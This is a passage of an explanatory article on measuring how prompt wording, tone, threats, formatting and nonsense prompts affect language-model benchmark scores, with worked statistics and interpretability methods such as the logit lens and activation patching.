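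The number of comparisons to correct for depends on which ones the tester planned. In Kumar and Dobariya's 570-question experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 17 more questions right with the neutral prompt than with the rude one. They found 25 questions that it got right only with the neutral prompt, so it got 8 right only with the rude one. McNemar's test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.005. However, these were the highest- and lowest-scoring of seven prompts, and seven prompts form 21 pairs. Multiplying the p-value by 21 to correct for this gives about 0.10. If they had planned only to compare the other six prompts with the neutral one, they would multiply by six instead, which gives about 0.03.

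Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a test that uses the wrong data. In the 2025 tone study, Holm's method would remove only one of the eight significant differences, because testing over runs had made most of the p-values so small.

Picking the highest score also exaggerates the effect, as with the 11 emotional sentences. Suppose 60 prompts are equally good and each measured score is the true accuracy plus an independent random error. The highest score will be about 2.3 standard errors above the true accuracy, on average. On a 100-question test with a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 4.8 points, so the highest-scoring prompt would appear to gain about 11 points even though it is no better than the others.

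In practice the errors are not independent, because every prompt is tested on the same easy and hard questions. This makes the exaggeration smaller. The best of Battle and Gollapudi's 60 messages for Llama2-70B was less than 4 points above the average. A permutation test can account for the shared questions. A program randomly shuffles each question's 60 right-or-wrong results among the prompts, then finds the highest total score. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a top score at least as high as the real one.

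### Test the winner on held-out questions

A more direct check is to choose a prompt using one set of questions, then compare it with the original prompt on a held-out set. This is a single comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The Star Trek prompt lost its lead on this check. If the tester uses the result to go back and choose a different prompt, the questions are no longer held out.

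Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show how much the top-ranked prompt can depend on which questions are sampled. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU and tested them on three small open models. For each model, they drew five random subsets of questions and ranked the prompts on each. With 200 MMLU questions per subset, Mistral-7B had a different top prompt on each of the five subsets.

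The full rankings were much more stable than first place. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark, the correlation between rankings from different subsets averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Bad prompts stayed near the bottom, but four different good prompts came first across the five subsets. A test of this size can therefore identify prompts to avoid, but the gap between the top two prompts may mean very little.

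Du and colleagues also chose a prompt on four subsets and tested it on the fifth. With 50 GSM8K questions per subset, Qwen2.5-7B's chosen prompts averaged 22.8% on the held-out subset, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Randomly sampling 50 questions would by itself give a standard deviation of about 6 points, and choosing different prompts each time probably explains some of the rest. To favour consistent prompts, they tried subtracting a standard error from each prompt's average before choosing, which gave better held-out scores in 6 of 18 settings and worse ones in 4. Independently drawn subsets may share questions, so a strict test would use subsets that don't overlap.

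### Repeat the comparison on other models

A wording effect can be real in one model and absent from another. Repeating the test on other models shows whether the effect holds for language models in general or only for the first model tested.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reused the instruction and some of the openings from the first tone study on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, released between July 2024 and April 2025. The models answered 1,446 questions on six subjects, each asked in a very polite, a neutral and a very rude tone. Cai and colleagues averaged ten runs for each question, then calculated confidence intervals across questions, which avoids the problem with the original t-test.

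Very rude prompts did slightly worse this time. They scored lower than another tone in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in 5, though many of these comparisons share data. Most of the differences were small. Across all the subjects, models and pairs of tones, 4 of 54 differences were significant, and chance alone would produce about 3. Cai and colleagues did not correct for making 54 comparisons. Their intervals imply that the smallest p-value was about 0.007, while a Bonferroni correction would require one below 0.001.

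The best evidence for an effect comes from pooling the three humanities subjects. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.94 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 3.14. This difference would remain significant after correcting for the 18 pooled comparisons. A few of the other intervals in the tables are not centred on the reported differences, so the tables probably contain some errors.

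The second paper by Dobariya and Kumar found effects that differ even in direction. On the 570 MMLU questions, a threatening prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points compared with a neutral one but lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano by 11 points. Their later experiment used the same number of questions and the same models. It made the opening phrases similar in length, at 18 to 25 words, and told the models to reason step by step. The spread between the best and worst of the seven tones changed a great deal:

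| Model | Spread in the second paper | Spread with similar lengths and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points | 3.0 points |

The two large effects mostly disappeared. The phrases and the reasoning instruction changed together, so the comparison does not show which change was responsible. Even so, it is evidence that an effect measured on hundreds of questions can depend on the rest of the setup. A tester should therefore repeat an important result with the system message and answer instructions that the model will have in use.

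### Small averages and large swings

Some wording effects are large on single questions but almost disappear when averaged across questions. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of politeness on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered each question 100 times under each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

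The two openings did about equally well over the whole set of 198 questions. On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 points, sometimes in favour of "please" and sometimes in favour of the order. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction and don't correct for having searched all 198 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap. If the model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 100 independent answers has a standard error of 7 points. Among 198 such differences, the largest in a given direction would typically be about 19 points.

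Reruns provide the right evidence here because the claim is about a particular question. The result also explains how one tester with a short list of questions could find that politeness helps a lot, while another with different questions could find the opposite.

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested threats and bribes. The eight additions to the prompt included a promise of a trillion-dollar tip and threats to kick a puppy or report the model to human resources. Five models from Google and OpenAI answered each question 25 times under each prompt. The questions were GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

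Testing eight additions on five models gives 40 comparisons with the original prompt for each benchmark. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, against about two expected by chance, and most of them involved two older Gemini models. Few of the differences were large. Adding "This is very important to my career!", a phrase from Li and colleagues' emotional prompts, changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's GPQA score by 4 points. The p-value was 0.002, which becomes 0.08 when multiplied by 40 to correct for the number of comparisons.

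One addition did much better, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 points. It was an instruction to play an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment and whose predecessor had been killed for not checking their work. Meincke and colleagues found no similar improvement in the other models and regard the gain as a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prompt also included an instruction to do the task fully, so the story may not be what helped. Because the gain was picked out of 80 comparisons, it would need to be repeated on new questions before anyone relied on it.

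The same report describes changes of up to 36 points on single questions, but the evidence for them is weaker than in the politeness test. With 25 answers under each prompt, the standard error of a difference can reach 14 points, and the largest of 198 differences could approach 40 points by chance. Scores vary less by chance on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so some of the changes may still be real. Collecting new answers to the questions with the largest changes would show whether those changes are real.

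A fourth Wharton report tested the effect of telling a model that it is an expert. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, who worked on the report, says that people once assumed such personas would really help, but that the personas matter less today.

### Check the scorer

A prompt can change a score by changing the form of the answers. If a scorer counts every answer it cannot read as wrong, then:

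accuracy = share of answers it can read × share of those that are right

Suppose a model gets 80% of its readable answers right under each of two prompts, but the scorer can read 98% of the answers under one prompt and 70% under the other. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the scores will be 78.4% and 56%, even though the model's ability in the subject may be the same. A tester can check for this by reporting the share of answers that were readable separately from the share of those that were correct, and by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong.

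Reading the answers can also reveal that a model did not answer the question. One of the Wharton prompts began with an email saying that the model would be shut down if it missed the question. With this prompt, the two Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro dropped sharply. Meincke and colleagues found that the models were responding to the email instead of answering the question. It was correct to give those responses no credit, but the lower score does not mean that the threat made the models worse at engineering.

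Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods cause much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. For multiple-choice questions, the older scoring method counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. For most open questions, a program extracts the answer from the model's response and compares it with the correct one. Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the response and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

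The largest change was for Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With option-probability scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

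A model judge is not always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, the text-matching program could recognise that two differently written expressions were equal, and its rankings were as consistent as the judge's. When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, most of the scores hardly changed.

Not all of the improvement on multiple-choice questions came from better marking, because switching methods also changed how the model answered. The first method compared the probabilities the model gave the options, while the second used a judge to mark answers the model had written out in full. The second is more relevant to someone who will use the model's written answers, but the large variation under the first was still a real change in the model's probabilities.

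The human check in the same paper also limits its conclusion. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were either right under every template or wrong under every template. With Gemma-2, the figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues describe this as high agreement, and a single different result out of 12 was enough to exclude a question from these percentages. The results still show that a better scorer can make the average almost constant while individual results continue to change. BenchDrift, a later study discussed below, also finds changes when a model does the judging.

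Strict output formats can still produce very large gaps. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 on seven benchmarks, asking the same questions with five sets of formatting instructions. One set asked for only the answer, while another required the answer in JSON, a format that lets software read labelled values. The index is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the five formats. A second measure is the equivalent difference in the share of answers that the scorer could read.

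| Model | Average gap in accuracy | Average gap in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most affected. When told to return JSON without extra formatting, it began 85.3% of its outputs with the marks that open a code block. The scorer could parse only 2.8% of the outputs and counted 0.7% as correct. This failure to follow the formatting instruction matters to anyone who needs working JSON, but the score is almost no evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions.

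Accuracy and readability rose and fell together across all 140,000 outputs, partly because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Mehta also limited every output to 24 tokens. One of the five formats required reasoning before the answer, which hardly fits within that limit, and an answer inside a code block might have been cut off. Some of the losses could therefore come from the limit rather than from the model's response to the wording. Qwen-2.5-72B did well with all five formats under the same limit, and its gap of 2.4 points is small enough to be mostly chance.

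The answer key is part of the scorer too. In the 2025 tone study, Dobariya and Kumar used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write both the questions and the answers. A mistake in the key would matter little on a question where tone made no difference. But where the rude prompt seemed to change a wrong answer to a right one, a mistake in the key could mean that it did the reverse. Correcting that one entry would turn a gain into a loss and reduce the two-question gap to zero.

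## Finding which part of the wording matters

When one prompt reliably beats another, the two usually differ in several ways. The better prompt may be longer, use more common words and end with a colon instead of a full stop. To find out which difference matters, a tester makes small edits and measures accuracy after each one. Most of these tests need only the model's outputs, though some methods of scoring individual words need access to the model's internals.

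### Changing one part at a time

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small language models, gives a simple example of a controlled edit. Each prompt has an instruction line, the question, a rule about the form of the answer and the cue "Answer:", and only the instruction line changes between versions. If the model's behaviour then changes by more than reruns would explain, the cause must be in that line, but the design doesn't show which words are responsible.

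A finer method is to delete one token at a time. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, scored each token by how much its removal changed the probabilities of the model's continuations. One of their prompts, for a small model trained on children's stories, was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." The final full stop scored 14.80, "Tom" 7.65 and "played" only 2.13. The full stop carries little meaning, but removing it leaves the model with an unfinished sentence to continue. A deletion score therefore reflects both the loss of the token and how its removal disrupts the surrounding text.

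Deletion can also miss a cause. If a prompt asks for step-by-step work twice, removing either request may change nothing, while removing both could lower the score a lot. One remedy is to keep deleting after the first removal. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) took fragments of Wikipedia text averaging 39 tokens and removed tokens as long as Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, still wrote exactly the same continuation. On average they could remove 61% of the tokens, and what was left was often not a sentence. The continuations were only about eight tokens long, so a long chain of thought might not stay the same after that much deletion.

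Replacing a token instead of deleting it keeps the prompt's length the same, but the replacement may itself improve or worsen the model's output. A tester should therefore try several replacements for each token.

### Controls for length, meaning and form

Adding a phrase also makes the prompt longer, so a comparison with the bare prompt can't separate the effect of the phrase's meaning from the effect of having more text. These invented additions show how a tester could separate them:

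| Addition to the prompt | What it keeps from the first phrase |
|---|---|
| Take a deep breath before you answer. | Everything |
| Breathe in slowly, and then reply. | Meaning and approximate length |
| Take a large coat before you answer. | Grammar and length |
| Before a answer breath you deep take. | Words and length, but not word order |
| (nothing) | Nothing |

If the sentence about the coat raised accuracy as much as the one about breathing, the idea of breathing could hardly be the cause. If the paraphrase kept the gain but the sentence about the coat did not, meaning would be a more likely cause. The tester needs several sentences of each kind, because any one of them may have an accidental effect. The tester should also match the sentences' lengths in tokens rather than words, using the tokeniser of the model being tested.

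Tone and grammar also need to be tested separately. The polite and rude openings in Dobariya and Kumar's first study differed in content and length as well as tone. A better design would compare a polite question, a polite command, a rude question and a rude command, all about equally long.

Repeating the edits on other models helps choose between explanations. An effect that depends on how one tokeniser splits a word should disappear in models that split it differently, while an effect of the word's meaning is more likely to remain. But even a correct explanation may apply to only some models. For instance, naming the separator in the prompt helped Llama-3.1-8B-instruct far more than Qwen2.5-7B-instruct.

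### Scoring tokens with gradients

With access to a model's internals, a tester can estimate the influence of every token at once. One common method uses the same kind of gradient as Liu and Chu's inequality. If x(i) is the vector of token i, its score is:

score(i) = x(i) · gradient of log P(correct answer) with respect to x(i)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The score estimates how much the log probability would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) uses gradient-based scores to compare prompts.

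The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is a large one. Programs that search for effective prompts have to allow for this. The version that Rakotonirina and colleagues used uses the gradients to pick the 256 most promising replacements at each position. It then runs the model on a random sample of 256 of these candidates and keeps the one that works best.

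Gradient scores can also miss part of a phrase's effect when a model reasons before answering. A phrase may influence the answer by changing the chain of thought. If the tester holds the chain of thought fixed when computing the gradient of the final answer, the score leaves out this influence.

### Shapley values and a two-phrase example

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a total change among the parts that produced it. The tester imagines adding the phrases to the prompt one by one, in every possible order. A phrase's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when it joins. Suppose two phrases, A and B, give these invented results:

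| Phrases in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 |
| A only | 0.66 |
| B only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.58 |

With two phrases there are two orders, so each value is the average of two changes:

A: ½ × [(0.66 − 0.60) + (0.58 − 0.62)] = +0.01

B: ½ × [(0.62 − 0.60) + (0.58 − 0.66)] = −0.03

The values add up to −0.02, which is the change from a prompt with neither phrase to a prompt with both. Shapley values always add up in this way, and that makes them attractive as a summary. But the +0.01 for A hides that A raises accuracy by six points on its own and lowers it by four beside B. The −0.03 for B makes B look harmful, although B on its own gains two points. A separate calculation measures how the phrases interact:

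0.58 − 0.66 − 0.62 + 0.60 = −0.10

Accuracy with both phrases is ten points lower than their separate gains would predict. Suppose each accuracy came from 1,000 questions and the tester treated the four scores as separate samples. The standard error would be about 1.5 points for A's Shapley value and 3 points for the interaction. The data would then give good evidence that the phrases interfere with each other, but almost none that A's Shapley value is positive.

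With only two phrases, the tester can report all four accuracies. Testing every combination of ten phrases would require 1,024 prompts, so people usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders of adding the phrases. Yang and colleagues' results with near-synonymous instructions suggest that real phrases can interfere with each other too.

### Does familiar wording work better?

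Edits and attribution scores can locate an effect, but they don't explain why one wording works better than another. The best-known general explanation is that models do better with wording that resembles their training text. Perplexity measures this kind of familiarity. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ:

perplexity = exp(−[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ given t₁) + … + log P(tₙ given all earlier tokens)] / n)

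If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the model.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested whether prompts with lower perplexity do better. They searched the training data of OPT, Meta's family of open models, for 108 prompts about news topics. Only nine appeared word for word, so they used perplexity as a substitute for counting how often each prompt occurs in the data. For each task they wrote a few prompts by hand and made about a hundred more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and translating them into other languages and back. They measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, including the text to classify but not the answer, and averaged it over 1,000 examples.

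The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for two of their models. A negative number means that more familiar prompts did better.

| Task | OPT, 175 billion parameters | Bloom, 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions in text | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical correctness | −0.04 | −0.25 |
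| Film reviews | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −0.20 |

Most of the correlations have the predicted sign, but several are close to zero. When Gonen and colleagues used the log probability of the correct label instead of accuracy, the correlation for film reviews with OPT was +0.35, which is significant but has the wrong sign. Prompt length does not explain the pattern, since its correlations with performance were weak and almost never significant.

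They also had the models translate single words into other languages, and the correlations were much more consistent. For OPT, they ranged from −0.44 to −0.48 across nine languages. This is weaker evidence than nine separate confirmations would be, because the prompts differed only in the name of the language. Prompts that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and better results. The quotation marks could help by showing where a word begins and ends, which would produce part of the correlation without familiarity playing any role. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation was weaker, at −0.28 to −0.38, but still significant for almost every language.

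The news prompts have a similar problem. OPT scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" A list of possible labels followed each prompt, so the word "label" may have helped by introducing the list, but the two questions differ in too many other ways to tell.

Gonen and colleagues then compared the three lowest-perplexity prompts for each task with the handwritten ones. The low-perplexity prompts scored 1.8 points higher on average with OPT and 2.3 points higher with Bloom. Without Newspop, where the gains were about 10 points, the averages would be about 0.3 and 1.0. On AG News, Bloom did 12.5 points worse with the low-perplexity prompts, despite the negative correlation in the table. The lowest-perplexity wording is an easy first guess when a tester has no labelled examples, but it can score much worse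 than a handwritten prompt.

Comparing the two models gives another reason for doubt. Of the ten prompts with the lowest perplexity, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 on average, but they shared only 3.1 of the ten most accurate. They largely agreed on which wording was familiar and much less on which worked best. (Models agree more about which rewordings do harm, as a later section describes.)

Perplexity is also a poor measure of clarity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a handful of generated texts. The two with the lowest perplexity are a text made up of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary. The text with the highest perplexity is well formed but uses the word "carrot" in an unusual place.

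*Adam's Law* (2026) proposes a simpler rule of choosing the paraphrase whose words are most frequent in any large collection of text. Its formula ignores word order, so a clear instruction and a scrambled version of it would get the same score. At best, a measure like this can rank sentences that already make sense.

### Nonsense prompts that work

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found that two small OPT models didn't need familiar wording to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. A program searched for five-token prompts that made the correct answers more likely, using up to 1,000 known facts for each type of question. One resulting prompt, the place name followed by the nonsense string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", beat the ordinary wording "belongs to the continent of".

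With the larger model (1.3 billion parameters), human-written prompts averaged 28.8% and machine-generated prompts averaged 46.1%. Their average perplexities were about 400 and 30,300, respectively. Prompts made of vectors that match no token in the vocabulary reached 58.0%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because only the machine-made prompts were tuned on the known facts. A machine-made prompt may also score higher by favouring an answer that is common in the data, and the word "Antarctica" in the example could have that effect. Even allowing for both problems, a prompt does not have to be familiar to work. Gonen and colleagues limited their claim to readable prompts that describe the task, so their correlations could still hold for those prompts.

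Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for nonsense that has the same effect as a given ordinary prompt. They sampled 100 answers to the ordinary prompt from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and looked for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. To measure the match, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, estimated as:

distance = average over the answers of [log P(answer given original) − log P(answer given twin)]

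The distance is zero when the two prompts give every answer the same probability. For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", at a distance of 4.4. When asked to guess the prompt from the answers, GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. The nonsense prompt was closer, but the search, unlike GPT-4, minimised this distance directly.

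Many of these prompts also worked on models that had no part in the search. Melamed and colleagues ran 100 prompts found with Vicuna on other models and had GPT-4 judge whether each response faithfully answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 of the prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. The transfer is less surprising because the search started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and recognisable pieces often survived. Besides "stars" in the example above, one twin contains "aerate soil" and another "data model for a driver", so a person could probably guess what some of them mean.

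### What models use in a nonsense prompt

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested which tokens in such prompts affect the output. For 208 Wikipedia fragments, they found ten-token nonsense prompts that made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as the fragment did. They could shorten 73% of these prompts without changing the continuation. The search always produces ten tokens, so some are probably there only to reach that length.

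The last token was by far the hardest to remove or replace. In one example, the prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among other fragments and ended with "they", and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the nonsense prompts never occurred in the model's training text, but the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token formed a pair about as common as those in ordinary writing. Familiar wording may therefore matter most where the continuation begins, and an average over the whole prompt would hide this.

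The two groups seemed to disagree about the remaining tokens. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. This usually disturbed nonsense prompts more than natural ones, and they concluded that even the garbled tokens mattered. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead tried the 10,000 most common tokens in each position of the shortened prompts. For 76% of the positions, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. Hundreds of unrelated tokens worked in some positions, but only near-synonyms, such as "Iran" for "Tehran", worked in others.

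These findings are compatible. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer harmless substitutes among the 10,000 candidates, so a random replacement would usually do damage. Testing a single placeholder can show that a position matters, but not whether the model needs that exact word, a related word or just something there.

Word order also mattered, even though it followed no recognisable grammar. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled every token except the last, the continuation changed almost completely, so the prompts are not just collections of keywords.

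Kervadec and colleagues looked for differences inside the models by recording which units were active in the part of each layer that processes each position separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. The units typical of machine-made prompts tended to respond to computer code, punctuation and odd characters. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural text, but they say they can't explain how it leads to correct answers.

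The 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that nonsense prompts work through a separate pathway. They made nonsense prompts for 17 open models with at most 3 billion parameters and for the children's-story model. A simple classifier could use a few of a model's internal values to tell nonsense prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. The researchers then set the most distinctive values to zero, which should have disrupted nonsense prompts more than natural ones if nonsense prompts relied on those values in a special way. In most layers, it disrupted both about equally. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, a summary of the group's work, reports no good evidence that a simple, dedicated set of internal directions makes these prompts work.

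In the models trained to follow instructions, the internal predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. They had to converge somewhat, because the search had selected nonsense prompts that gave nearly the same output.

Where the training text was available, the 2025 study also found that nonsense prompts contained rarer tokens than natural ones. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the models may have had too little training on these tokens, which could make the tokens easy for the search to exploit. If so, we learn something about the search program but little about which words a person should choose.

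### Technical terms and explicit instructions

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied word choice in readable prompts. The researchers took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and writing stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash made ten new versions of each by paraphrasing it, changing its style, making it vaguer, or adding irrelevant background or typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

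Instructions with high average scores also tended to score consistently across versions. These instructions used technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" unusually often. Xie and colleagues conclude that such words make the prompt less ambiguous to the model.

The correlation gives only weak support for this. One very bad answer among 11 both lowers the average and increases the spread, so the two measures are partly linked by arithmetic. The judge also saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the full scale and to score even subtle differences differently, which probably exaggerated the spread. More importantly, the word counts compare different instructions. An instruction that contains "algorithm" is probably about programming, and the model may simply be good at programming.

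Their second experiment is better evidence because it edits the prompts. A program added technical terms and explicit directions to ordinary requests, with 2,000 samples for each type of task:

| Task | Average score before and after | Standard deviation before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Health questions | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
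| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The spread fell on every task, but the average also fell for health questions and creative writing. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower averages to the added constraints, which rule out some unusual but good answers along with the bad ones.

Some of the edits also changed the task. One changed a request for a Python function that sorts a list to name QuickSort, a particular sorting method. Specifying the method should make answers vary less, but that would be an effect of the changed task rather than the wording. A test of the wording alone would replace a vague phrase with a technical term that means exactly the same thing.

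## Looking for the cause inside the model

Editing a prompt can show which words change a score, but not what those words change inside the model. To find that out, researchers need the model's weights and the values it computes while producing an answer, which companies usually keep private for their best models. Every model in this section has fewer than 10 billion parameters.

It makes sense to start with the methods that only read internal values. They take little work, and their results suggest where to try the more laborious methods that change those values.

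### Reading the internal values

The logit lens needs only a model and a prompt. *How to think step-by-step* (2024), a study of reasoning prompts, credits it to a 2020 post by a blogger called nostalgebraist. A model normally converts the residual stream into token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier:

probabilities at layer k = softmax(U · normalise(x(k)))

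Here x(k) is the residual stream at one position after layer k. Multiplying by U, a table of numbers from the end of the model, gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

To study a wording effect, a researcher would run both prompts and check how the possible answers rank at each layer, at the position just before the answer. If the right answer becomes the top-ranked answer at layer 20 under both wordings but loses that rank at layer 28 under one of them, the researcher would look for the cause in the later layers. If the right answer never ranks first under the worse wording, the difference probably arises earlier.

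The lens can miss an answer, because U suits vectors from the last layer and earlier layers may store the same information in another form. A token that leads halfway through may also have no influence on the final answer. (The next section describes what the lens shows about filler tokens.)

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label for each prompt, such as whether the model answered it correctly, from the model's internal values. The simplest probe learns a list of weights w and a number b so that w·x + b is positive for one label and negative for the other, where x is the list of internal values for a prompt. If the probe can predict the labels of prompts outside its training set, the internal values contain information about the label.

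For a wording effect, that may mean very little, because polite and rude prompts contain different words and a probe should be able to tell them apart. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a simple probe can miss information that is there, a complex one can learn accidental patterns, and neither shows that the model uses the information. For example, a classifier could recognise the nonsense prompts in the previous section by values that seemed to play no special role in making them work.

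### Copying values from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests whether a value inside the model affects its answer, by copying that value from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checking whether the answer changes. Poonia and Jain (2025) used this method to study personas in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct the MMLU questions with a system message that gave the model an identity, such as a good student or an Asian student. Only one token differed between identities, so any two prompts lined up position by position.

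Suppose the model gets a question right as a "good student" and wrong as a "bad student". The method then has four steps:

1. Run the "good" prompt and save the output of each part of each layer.
2. Run the "bad" prompt and record the logits of the four answer options.
3. Run the "bad" prompt again, but at the position of the word "bad", replace one layer part's output with the value saved from the "good" run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
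4. Record the logits again and compare them.

These invented logits show a possible result:

| Run | A | B (correct) | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good student" | 10.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| "Bad student" | 11.5 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| "Bad student" with the copied value | 11.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

Poonia and Jain's main measure is the rise in the correct option's logit minus the rise in the mean of all four:

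(11.8 − 11.0) − (10.1 − 10.0) = 0.7

The two prompts differ by 1.0 on the same measure, so copying the value recovers 70% of the difference. It also changes the answer from A to B.

Another measure would give a different share. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) uses the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival. In the example, that lead is 2.0 with the "good" prompt, −0.5 with the "bad" one and 0.8 after patching, so the copied value recovers 1.3 of the 2.5 difference, or 52%. It is best to choose the measure before seeing the results.

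A result like this shows that, for this question, a change at one place in the model is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs the value at that place to get the question right. To test that, the researcher would copy in the opposite direction, from the "bad" run to the "good" one, and see whether the right answer disappears. The result also doesn't show what the copied value represents, though comparing several pairs of words can help. In Poonia and Jain's tests, swapping "good" and "sharp", which mean nearly the same thing here, had a noticeably smaller effect than other swaps.

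Patching is harder between a prompt that contains a phrase and one that lacks it, because their token positions no longer match. One solution is to replace the phrase with an unrelated one that has the same number of tokens, like the sentence about a large coat in the previous section.

Poonia and Jain found the largest effects in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3 and in attention in layers 9 to 11. The MLP is the part of a layer that works on each position separately. In the first layer, patching the MLP at the persona word alone had almost as much effect as patching it at every position. They propose that early layers build the meaning of the persona and that attention in the middle layers then uses it to shape the answer.

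Some of these results were inevitable because the two prompts differ at a single word. Every later difference must start there, and only attention can carry it to the position where the answer appears. The results for single attention heads are more informative. Some heads attended unusually strongly to words for racial identities, and that attention fell when Poonia and Jain replaced early MLP values with values from prompts with personas such as a good or bad student.

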